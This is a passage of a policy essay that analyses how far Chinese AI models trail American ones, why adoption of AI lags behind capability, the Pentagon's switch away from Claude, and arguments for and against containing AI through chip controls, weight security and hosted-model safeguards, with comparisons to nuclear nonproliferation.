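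The measured lead has both shrunk and grown. In the test-by-test comparison, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and then grew on both public and private tests. SCSP estimated from Epoch AI's chart that the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by November. The later scores for Fable 5 and Kimi K3 were only 5 points apart. A single strong release can shift the gap this much, so a few months of widening or narrowing are weak evidence of where it will be a year later.

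### How a constant lag can hide a growing difference

METR tracks AI progress with the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need for it. In November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR estimated that time horizons on its tasks, which are mostly about software, were doubling every 3.6 months. If horizons double every d months and the follower is L months behind, then:

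number of doublings = L ÷ d

leader's horizon ÷ follower's horizon = 2^(L ÷ d)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a four-month lag contains 1.1 doublings, so the leader can handle tasks 2.2 times as long as the follower can. A seven-month lag contains 1.9 doublings, and the leader's tasks are 3.8 times as long. The same lags gave a smaller lead when progress was slower. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was a doubling about every seven months. The last row of the table assumes that progress speeds up again.

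| Time to double | Four-month lag | Seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.6 doublings, 1.5 times as long | 1 doubling, twice as long |
| 3.6 months | 1.1 doublings, 2.2 times as long | 1.9 doublings, 3.8 times as long |
| 2 months | 2 doublings, 4 times as long | 3.5 doublings, 11 times as long |

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles at a constant rate, a follower with a fixed lag keeps the same ratio to the leader, but the difference in hours grows. METR reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. A follower four months behind would manage about 12.5 hours, a difference of 14.5. After another year at the same pace, the leader would reach about 270 hours and the follower, still four months behind, about 125, making the difference ten times as large. If the doubling time shortens, the ratio grows too.

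A follower's lag can also shrink without the follower catching up in capability. If the leader's horizon doubles every seven months, a follower seven months behind has half the leader's horizon. It still has half if the lag and the doubling time both fall to 3.6 months. The lag has nearly halved, but only because the leader is improving faster.

It is uncertain whether progress will keep speeding up. In September 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told Lambert in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* that the measurements OpenAI and Anthropic had published were not strong evidence that AI progress was about to become self-sustaining. METR's later estimate shows fast progress but is compatible with Denain's view, because horizons can double quickly without AI progress being self-sustaining.

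The calculation also uses lags from other tests, and a general index may understate how far followers trail on long tasks. In November 2025 METR estimated a time horizon of just under an hour for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, about the same as for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had come out more than eight months earlier. This is only one comparison, and an older one.

Whether the lag in months or the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's matters more depends on the danger. If a capability becomes dangerous at a fixed level, the lag matters more because it limits how long defenders have before the capability is widely available. This period is related to what Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer. In a contest between the leader and the follower, such as attack and defence in cyberspace, the ratio matters more. A constant lag would then give the leader a growing advantage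 without giving defenders any extra time.

### If the leader slowed down

Every lag described so far comes from a period when the leading developers were advancing as fast as they could. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how large the gap would be if American companies deliberately slowed down ("pacing") without any agreement from China. That gap cannot be inferred from the current lag, because part of the followers' progress comes from the leader and might slow down with it.

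They divide Chinese capabilities into two groups. Homegrown capabilities come from domestic computing power, talent and data. Those derived from the United States come from smuggled chips, distillation, practice tasks bought for reinforcement learning, espionage, researchers who return from American companies, and Chinese developers' use of American models in their work. They think distillation deserves particular attention because its influence may be large and it is comparatively easy to fix.

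A small example shows why the division matters. Suppose the follower is four months behind and has been advancing at the leader's speed, so the gap has been constant. A share h of its progress is homegrown. The leader now slows to half speed. If the follower's derived progress also falls by half, the follower advances at h + (1 − h) × 0.5 of the old speed, and each month it closes this much of the gap:

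h + (1 − h) × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 × h

If h is 0.5, the follower gains a quarter of a month every month and catches up after 16 months. But derived progress may not slow immediately, because the leader's existing models are better than the follower's and so still worth copying. If derived progress continues at the old rate, the follower gains half a month every month and catches up after eight months, whatever the value of h. The leader could also block derived progress, and the follower would then advance at speed h.

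| Homegrown share of the follower's progress | Derived progress continues as before | Derived progress halves | Derived progress stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | Level after 8 months | Level after 40 months | The gap grows |
| 50 per cent | Level after 8 months | Level after 16 months | The gap stays at 4 months |
| 80 per cent | Level after 8 months | Level after 10 months | Level after about 13 months |

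These times are proportional to the initial gap, so they would be 75 per cent longer if that gap were seven months. All gaps here are in months of progress at the leader's original speed. The table leaves out theft of a model's weights, which could eliminate the whole lead in a day.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives estimates that imply a rough value for h. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models. The Chinese company's own research would then run at about 53 per cent (1 ÷ 1.9) of the American company's speed. The American company could slow to half speed and roughly keep its lead, provided that it stopped nearly all derived progress. Otherwise it would lose a four-month lead in about eight to 15 months. This calculation is only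 a starting point, because it treats compute as the only difference between the companies and relies on Parrack's guess about how compute converts to speed.

The homegrown share may also change. Followers could use their own improving models to speed up their research, or their governments could respond to an American slowdown by giving them more chips. A follower that caught up would have no better model to copy, so it could pull ahead only at its homegrown speed.

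SCSP acknowledges that benchmark data alone cannot separate Chinese engineering gains from the effects of distillation. Counts of exchanges with a rival's model cannot separate them either, however large the counts are. SCSP reports Anthropic's claim that four Chinese companies had at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

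AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) says Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train Chinese ones. These documents are good evidence that the practice is common, but they don't measure how much it helps. A company could measure that by training a model with and without the American output. It could also have some teams work without American models for a while, to measure how much those models help its staff.

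Good evidence that a follower is making its own progress would be a result it achieved before there was one to copy, or a new method that leaders later adopted from it. *America First*, an essay on American AI policy, says that K3 borrows something from American models, but also that Chinese laboratories developed techniques that have become central to American ones. The essay calls it very plausible that slowing American progress would also slow open models elsewhere, which corresponds to the middle column of the table.

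American and Chinese developers borrow from each other, which makes it harder to tell homegrown work from derived work. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. If an American company improves a Chinese model and a Chinese company then learns from the result, part of what the Chinese company seems to have derived from American work was originally Chinese.

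The restrictions of late 2026 may provide better evidence. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind under export controls and a crackdown on distillation, but *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* predicts that losing access to American models would not slow them much. A longer lag alone would not settle the disagreement, because Chinese companies are losing chips and access to American models at the same time. Comparing companies that have similar chip supplies but relied on American models to different degrees would be more informative. If the companies that relied on them heavily fell further behind the others, the difference would roughly measure how much of their progress had come from distillation.

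## Why access to a capability is not yet use of it

Even when a follower catches up with the leader, neither company's model changes how a hospital or a factory works until people there use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, fewer than 1 per cent of people on ChatGPT used such models on any given day, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Use rose sharply only when OpenAI released GPT-5 and made ChatGPT choose the model automatically.

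Invention, availability and adoption can happen at quite different times. Invention is the first time anyone produces a capability. The capability becomes available to other people when they could choose to use it, for example by paying for a service or downloading the weights. They adopt it when they use it regularly.

### Why adoption may take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades even if the models improve quickly. They use "diffusion" to mean the growth of use across a society, not the spread of a capability between developers. Narayanan's slides of the same title divide the path from a new method to its economic effects into four stages.

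| Stage | Example | How researchers measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps people at work | Unreliability, and the effort of fitting a model to real tasks |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning time and safety |
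| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Where mistakes can do serious harm, people have good reason to adopt new tools slowly. Epic, a maker of hospital software, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied on doctors having already spotted the illness. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

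Their main historical case, taken from the economic historian Paul David, is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, yet electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Many owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, which saved them little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work. This change required different buildings, and workers with more autonomy and different training.

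How much people use a technology matters as well as how many use it. One survey found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. They give the resulting rise in labour productivity as 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made an assisted hour about 25 per cent more productive:

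productivity gain = share of hours with AI × gain per assisted hour

0.5% × 25% = 0.125%

3.5% × 25% = 0.875%

At the upper figure, a model twice as helpful would raise the total gain to 1.75 per cent if people used it no more than before. Using the old model for 30 per cent of their hours would raise it to 7.5 per cent. People may also use AI more if the model is better, but they still have to change how they work.

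Others argue that adoption over the same period was very fast. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) states that 40 per cent of American employees use AI at work, up from 20 per cent two years earlier, and calculates that AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet about five. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons count users without considering how many hours they spend using the technology. Earlier technologies were also harder to try, since a personal computer cost far more than access to a chatbot. They are also unpersuaded by ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in two months, because a year later it apparently had only 200 million. Early users can sign up out of curiosity long before organisations change how they work.

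### Aircraft carriers and machine tools

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that who adopts a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Change is harder for organisations that define their task narrowly, spend little on experiments, or have long-settled habits. An expensive innovation that requires little reorganisation favours rich states, but when an innovation requires a lot of reorganisation, newcomers may overtake richer rivals who know all about it.

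The aircraft carrier is one of Horowitz's cases. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flat deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918, and its navy led all others in carriers when the First World War ended. But that same year the government had merged the navy's air service into the new Royal Air Force, which had other priorities. The navy did not regain full control of its aircraft until 1939. In the meantime, its admirals thought of carriers mainly as support for battleships, useful for finding an enemy fleet and slowing it down.

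The US Navy started later, in 1922, with the *Langley*, a converted coal ship. It had created an aviation bureau the year before, and from 1926 the law allowed only officers qualified in aviation to command carriers, so an ambitious officer could make a career in flying. Joseph Reeves, who commanded the aircraft squadrons, had crews park planes on the deck and roughly tripled the number the *Langley* could operate. In a 1929 exercise, the carrier *Saratoga* left the battleships behind and surprised the defenders of the Panama Canal with a mock air attack. Japan, whose naval pilots had trained under a British mission in the early 1920s, attacked Pearl Harbor with six carriers in 1941.

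Britain had other reasons for moving slowly, including tight budgets and the expectation of fighting within reach of land-based aircraft, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of organisation. But lack of access can't explain the delay, because Britain had the ships first and taught one of the navies that overtook it. Armed forces may face a similar problem with AI. Dumbacher (2025) argues in *The Path of Most Resistance* that an information technology has a military effect only once someone integrates it with hardware or infrastructure.

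Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, makes a comparable argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises it, past technological revolutions favoured the country that built the institutions to spread a technology across its economy, whether or not it had pioneered the technology.

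One of Ding's cases is the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century, when machine tools such as lathes and milling machines spread through its industry. British engineers had pioneered many of these tools. American gun-makers, including the federal armouries, developed specialised versions that cut metal parts so uniformly that workers could assemble them with little hand filing. They did not keep the methods secret, and in 1854 a British delegation toured American factories and bought machines for the government's rifle works at Enfield.

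In the United States, the methods spread from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars, partly because skilled mechanics changed employers. Colleges founded with federal land grants trained large numbers of engineers, and manufacturers gradually agreed on common screw sizes. Germany was stronger in the newest science-based industry, and its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes. By the First World War, however, the United States had the leading industrial economy. Ding attributes this largely to how widely ordinary engineering skill had spread. But the country also had cheap resources, a huge home market, and high wages that gave owners a reason to buy machines, and the effects of these advantages are hard to separate from that of skill.

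### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025, nearly any American business could buy access to a leading AI model, but the Census Bureau's regular business survey found that fewer than one in ten used AI to produce goods or services. This is consistent with 40 per cent of employees using AI at work, because most businesses are small and employees may use AI that their employer has not formally adopted.

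In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2025*, 88 per cent of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its business, but only 39 per cent reported any effect on operating profit. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such a gap. Profits are an imperfect measure of adoption, though, because if every company in an industry uses AI to cut its costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged.

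Companies can buy the same models, so *The Deployment Wall* (2026) attributes differences in their results to absorptive capacity, an organisation's ability to recognise, take in and apply outside knowledge. An unprepared organisation can do worse with better technology than a prepared one does with inferior technology. For example, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an American defence official said work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home. The department had its own platform with frontier models, but the official couldn't use it to build agents or connect it to an inbox. The times are one person's estimate, but frontier models were available in both places, so the difference comes mostly from how the official could use them.

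Some American companies now choose models that are behind the frontier. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied a lot on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, which he called very good, fast and cheap. Wu (2026), in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?*, contrasts Chinese open-weight models with Chinese solar panels and batteries. China's factories kept what they learned from making those goods, but much of the learning from an open-weight model goes to whoever adapts it. If Ding is right, the United States could gain more from a Chinese model than China does, provided American companies use it more widely.

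### Attackers, agents and AI laboratories

A criminal can use AI to break into a hospital's network without retraining a workforce or waiting for a regulator. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that AI can make rare expertise widely available and give average criminals an outsized advantage. Horowitz's theory also suggests that small, new groups may adopt a capability first. Suicide bombing, another of the book's cases, costs little, and newer groups took it up more readily than old ones with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA.

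Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. They say so in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), a reply to Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability. Automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, yet defenders benefited, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. For biological weapons, they point to the steps that remain after an attacker has the information, such as obtaining materials and equipment and acquiring practical skill.

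The problem with this reply is that many defenders are slow to adopt technology. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the poorly defended, and say that protecting them will take investment and planning. If attackers can use a model on the day it appears and a hospital needs two years, slow adoption makes the danger worse. The security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warn that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months, according to The Guardian's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026). A software supplier can protect many slow organisations at once by using AI to find flaws and sending out repairs automatically, though this helps less with old equipment that nobody updates.

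AI may also speed up its own adoption. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that advanced AI would spread slowly. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, people who expect rapid adoption think highly capable systems will learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve their own deployment problems.

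How much time this would save depends on how much of the work agents can do. Suppose an organisation needs ten years to adopt AI fully. Four of them go on technical work, such as connecting databases and writing software, and six on approvals, retraining and reorganisation. If agents do the technical work ten times as fast, adoption takes:

4 ÷ 10 + 6 = 6.4 years

Even infinitely fast agents would leave a delay of six years. Narayanan and Kapoor make essentially this argument. They find that earlier technology has already sped up the tasks AI takes over, so these are seldom the ones holding an organisation back, while regulation and other outside constraints remain. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

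Their reply is less convincing about new companies. A company that starts out with AI agents has no old routines to change, and if it takes an established rival's customers, the industry changes even if the rival never adapts. Newcomers have less of an advantage in medicine or aviation, where they need the same licences as everyone else.

AI research has few such barriers, because the companies that make the models can use them at once. In Anthropic's *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (December 2025), engineers and researchers at the company estimated that they used Claude in about 60 per cent of their work, roughly double the share a year earlier. Most thought they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work, so even here adoption was incomplete. Still, using AI in AI research could speed up the growth of capabilities while most of the economy changes slowly.

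Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an AI system cannot remove the outside obstacles to its use by improving its own design. But in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Their answer applies mainly to effects that require many people to use AI. It is less reassuring about a single developer with a capability nobody else has, or about incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

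### How use becomes hard to give up

A capability can become irreversible when someone publishes the model's weights. It can also become irreversible more slowly, as people come to depend on it, even if one company controls the only copy.

If one clerk with an AI system can do all the work of an office with twelve clerks, the office could switch the system off in the first month and return to the old way that afternoon. Five years later, the other eleven clerks have left and nobody remembers the old procedures. Switching the system off is technically as easy as before, but the office would first have to hire and train eleven people. The money already spent on the system is irreversible in the economic sense, and hiring and training add a further cost that grows as people rely on the system more.

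In 2026, the US Department of Defense had access to Claude but disagreed with Anthropic over how it could be used. Anthropic had announced a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved for classified military networks. The company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on all lawful uses. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that an official conceded Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rivals were behind in specialised government work. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, recalled a "whoa moment" when its leaders realised how much they might depend on one supplier, according to Fortune (2026).

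In early March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using its products. A source close to Palantir, a large defence contractor, said it was "simple to swap out the models" in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The software and procedures around the model were harder to change. According to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, its system for analysing intelligence and helping select targets, because developers had built the prompts and workflows it used with Anthropic's programming tool. The head of another contractor said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

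Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. Others put off replacing Claude because they were still building workflows with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping that the government and Anthropic would settle.

Even so, the department moved most of its work within about six months. On September 10, Michael said that about 90 per cent had moved, that Maven had done so months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. A federal appeals court upheld the ban later in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Michael told Vincent that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. He had an interest in describing the change as a success, and the 90 per cent figure does not account for lost productivity. But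 the move was considerably faster than the contractor's certification estimate had suggested.

The department gave up one company's product but kept the capability by turning to competitors such as OpenAI and xAI. If the government had wanted its forces to stop using such models altogether, they would have had no replacement, and many more staff would have gone back to working by hand. Michael concluded that the department should use several models. Using several makes it easier to drop any one supplier but does not reduce dependence on AI, and may increase it if staff feel safer building their work around AI.

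American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models could become dependent in the same way. The Pentagon's experience suggests that a single company could probably switch within months if it found a comparable model it could afford. A government would find it harder to get every company to switch. The Pentagon could give orders to its own staff and contractors and ask them to report where they used Claude, but nobody has a full list of the companies that run Chinese models on their own machines. Each company would also have to rebuild its own software.

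## Containing a capability by restricting chips, weights and access

The Pentagon could order its staff and contractors to stop using Claude, but no government can recall a model that people around the world have already downloaded. Supporters of containment therefore want states and companies to act earlier, while a few organisations still control the chips, the weights and outsiders' access to the models.

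### The case for containment

The best-known plan comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They compare AI that could help engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid to the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Their nonproliferation plan aims to keep such AI from terrorists and other "rogue actors", while a separate plan relies on threats of sabotage to restrain the great powers. They expect rival powers to cooperate against terrorists out of self-interest, as when the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed.

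Compute security, one of the plan's three parts, means knowing where every advanced chip is and stopping smugglers. A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned resale. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, use tamper-evident cameras between visits, and confirm that owners had destroyed any chips they wrote off as obsolete.

New built-in software could make smuggled chips less useful. A chip could exchange signals with several landmarks and time the replies. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the chip sends its signal, the landmark is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Several such limits together can show which country the chip is in, and the software could shut the chip down if it is in a forbidden country. Chips could also stop working unless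 the seller regularly renewed a digital permit. Or they could connect only to an approved list of other chips, so that a smuggler could not combine hundreds of them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers can deliver, but not to work perfectly.

Information security protects weights and research ideas. Companies would limit access to the employees who need it, and governments would warn companies about hackers' methods and help them vet staff. States would also agree to ban publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Hendrycks and colleagues think publishing such a model could be far worse than a rival superpower stealing it, because terrorists are much more likely than states to create a bioweapon.

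Safeguards apply to models that the developer still hosts. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and filters scan requests and answers. "Circuit breakers" interrupt the model when its internal activity indicates that it is working on something weapons-related. Identity checks let a virologist ask questions that an anonymous user may not, and let the developer ban anyone who abuses the service. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to test these protections and make developers partly liable for catastrophic misuse. They prefer liability to licensing because good practice changes every year.

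Several imperfect layers can add up to strong protection when an attacker has to get through all of them. If an identity check, a filter and a trained refusal each stop nine attempts in ten, and fail independently, only one attempt in a thousand succeeds. But an attacker needs only one route to a capability, which could be training a model, obtaining finished weights or using a hosted service. Tight control of chips is therefore little help if a hosted model has weak safeguards, and even strong safeguards do little once someone has published the weights of an equally capable model.

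### Why a fixed level of capability is hard to contain

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that trying to block access to advanced AI indefinitely would be ineffective and would harm freedom. She agrees that advanced AI could make mass attacks easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society is not ready.

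The argument depends on whether a policy targets the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems at the time, or a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice produce smallpox. A government targeting the frontier can concentrate on a few enormous computing clusters, because the frontier keeps getting more expensive to reach. More and more people can reach a fixed capability as its cost falls.

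If training a model with a dangerous capability took 100,000 chips today and that number fell tenfold a year, in line with Epoch AI's best guess for training compute, it would take 1,000 chips after two years and ten after four. If the number fell only threefold a year, it would still reach ten in less than nine years. Inspectors who started with a few dozen data centres would eventually have to watch universities and small offices. Each year, their inspections would affect far more people who had done nothing wrong, and would still miss more violators.

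Toner imagines nuclear technology improving in the same way, so that a bomb needed less and less uranium at lower and lower enrichment. At first, governments could track enrichment plants and large stocks of uranium. Eventually they would have to monitor anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Controls aimed at the frontier avoid this problem. Toner thinks that chip export controls could limit how many developers can build the largest clusters, although they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. She also thinks that chip features like those Hendrycks and colleagues propose might help verify an agreement between the United States and China. Even the frontier may be harder to monitor than it looks, because most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below the old reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

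Supporters of nonproliferation could reply that defenders will have better models than attackers, so only the frontier matters. Toner accepts that this will sometimes work. It seems more plausible for software than for disease. If developers use a new model to repair the flaws that older models can exploit, the ability needed for an attack rises rather than staying fixed. A pathogen that could kill people in 2026 will probably still be able to in 2030, unless someone has developed and distributed a vaccine or treatment.

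The two sides disagree less about temporary measures. Toner supports keeping new models private for months or years while defenders prepare. She has found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two. She also admits that preparation may fail if progress is very fast. So her argument is strong against permanent containment, but there is still a good case for delay, especially when defenders have a plan for using the time.

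In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear controls were enforceable because every bomb needed enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. They call containment brittle because one breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it and leave an unprepared society exposed. They compare containment to the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which included export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed the code of one encryption method on T-shirts, and courts and officials eventually rolled back the restrictions.

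Chips are a physical bottleneck for anyone who wants to train a leading model or serve millions of people, but they hardly limit someone who only wants to run a few copies of a published model. The number of chips needed for a given ability also keeps falling, whereas the amount of material needed for a nuclear bomb has stayed roughly the same. The International Atomic Energy Agency still counts 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one.

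### What nuclear controls achieved

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might be able to build nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Ten states have built them, and nine still have them. Carl Robichaud, who directs grants on nuclear risk, explains in Asterisk why so few have done so.

| Period | States that acquired nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Before the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 | United States (1945), Soviet Union (1949), United Kingdom (1952), France (1960), China (1964), Israel (1967) |
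| After the treaty | India (first test 1974), South Africa (around 1980, since dismantled), Pakistan (first tests 1998), North Korea (first test 2006) |

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to help others get them and to negotiate disarmament in good faith, with no deadline. The other members promised not to acquire the weapons and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear work. In return, they could get help with peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty was weak at first. France and China stayed out for more than two decades, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

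India's 1974 nuclear test led other governments to do more to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Exporters agreed on a list of nuclear equipment that they would sell only if the buyer accepted inspections, and later coordinated their rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States renewed its promises to defend allies that had no nuclear weapons, and it pressed South Korea to abandon its weapons programme. The Soviet Union restrained its own allies.

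Governments also stopped nuclear programmes by force, pressure and payment. Israeli aircraft bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and United Nations inspectors dismantled Iraq's secret programme after the 1991 Gulf War. Libya gave up its equipment in 2003 after years of sanctions and secret talks with Britain and the United States, but sanctions did not stop North Korea's programme. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine traded the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory for economic and security assistance.

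Nuclear weapons have been easier to contain because they require enriched uranium or plutonium. A state that knows how to build a bomb still needs kilograms of one or the other, and making them usually takes large, specialised plants that few other industries need. Inspectors can measure the material and check whether any is missing. But under a basic inspection agreement they see only what a state declares, and in the 1990s they discovered that Iraq, North Korea and Romania had hidden nuclear work from them. About 140 states have since accepted stricter inspections.

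Control of materials was only part of the reason most states never built nuclear weapons. Robichaud argues that most weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against the bomb, including some, such as Sweden, that had seriously considered it. This makes the precedent less encouraging for AI in general, because an ally under American protection could do without a bomb more easily than any country could do without AI that its hospitals and businesses want. The precedent is more relevant to a narrow capability, such as designing pathogens, that most governments would want nobody to have.

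The nuclear record is much closer to containment than to delay, since only four more states have built nuclear weapons in over half a century, and one of them gave them up. Robichaud is also encouraged by how much the early rules improved, but that took about three decades, whereas openly released AI models have been matching the abilities of closed ones in less than a year.

### Export controls on chips

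The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data centre. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued a rule to close this route. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026.

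As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, has a score of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly:

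12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

In a year, 760 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would perform about 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than ten times that amount, or 10²⁶ operations, so for now the rule should stop a Chinese company from training a comparable model in one foreign data centre without a licence. But if the compute needed for a fixed ability falls tenfold a year, a company could train an equally good model without exceeding the limit in about a year's time. Toner's distinction therefore applies here too, because the rule may keep Chinese developers from the frontier for longer than it keeps them from any particular capability.

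The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned businesses. It removes an export classification for model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025 and its successor declined to enforce. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

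It is too early to measure the rule's effects, but a chip shortage was already limiting Chinese developers. Shen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers to Kimi K3 in July because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Restricted chips may also have reached Chinese developers despite the controls. Yu (2026) reports in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that Moonshot was accused of using export-controlled Nvidia hardware to develop the model.

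Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). How much further it would fall behind American companies depends on how much each release improves on the last. With a release every six months, its newest model is three months old on average, and with a release every 12 months, it would be six months old. If each release still included all the progress Moonshot would otherwise have made over those 12 months, its average lag would grow by only three months. If each release improved on the last by only as much as before, Moonshot would advance at half its old speed, and its lag would grow by six months every year.

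Moonshot's competitor Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters, in November. A source told The Business Times that the release was delayed partly because of American companies' defences against distillation, and that the new chip rule could push it into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters but, according to the company, performs as well as models of two to three trillion. If the company is right, better design can make up for some of the missing chips.

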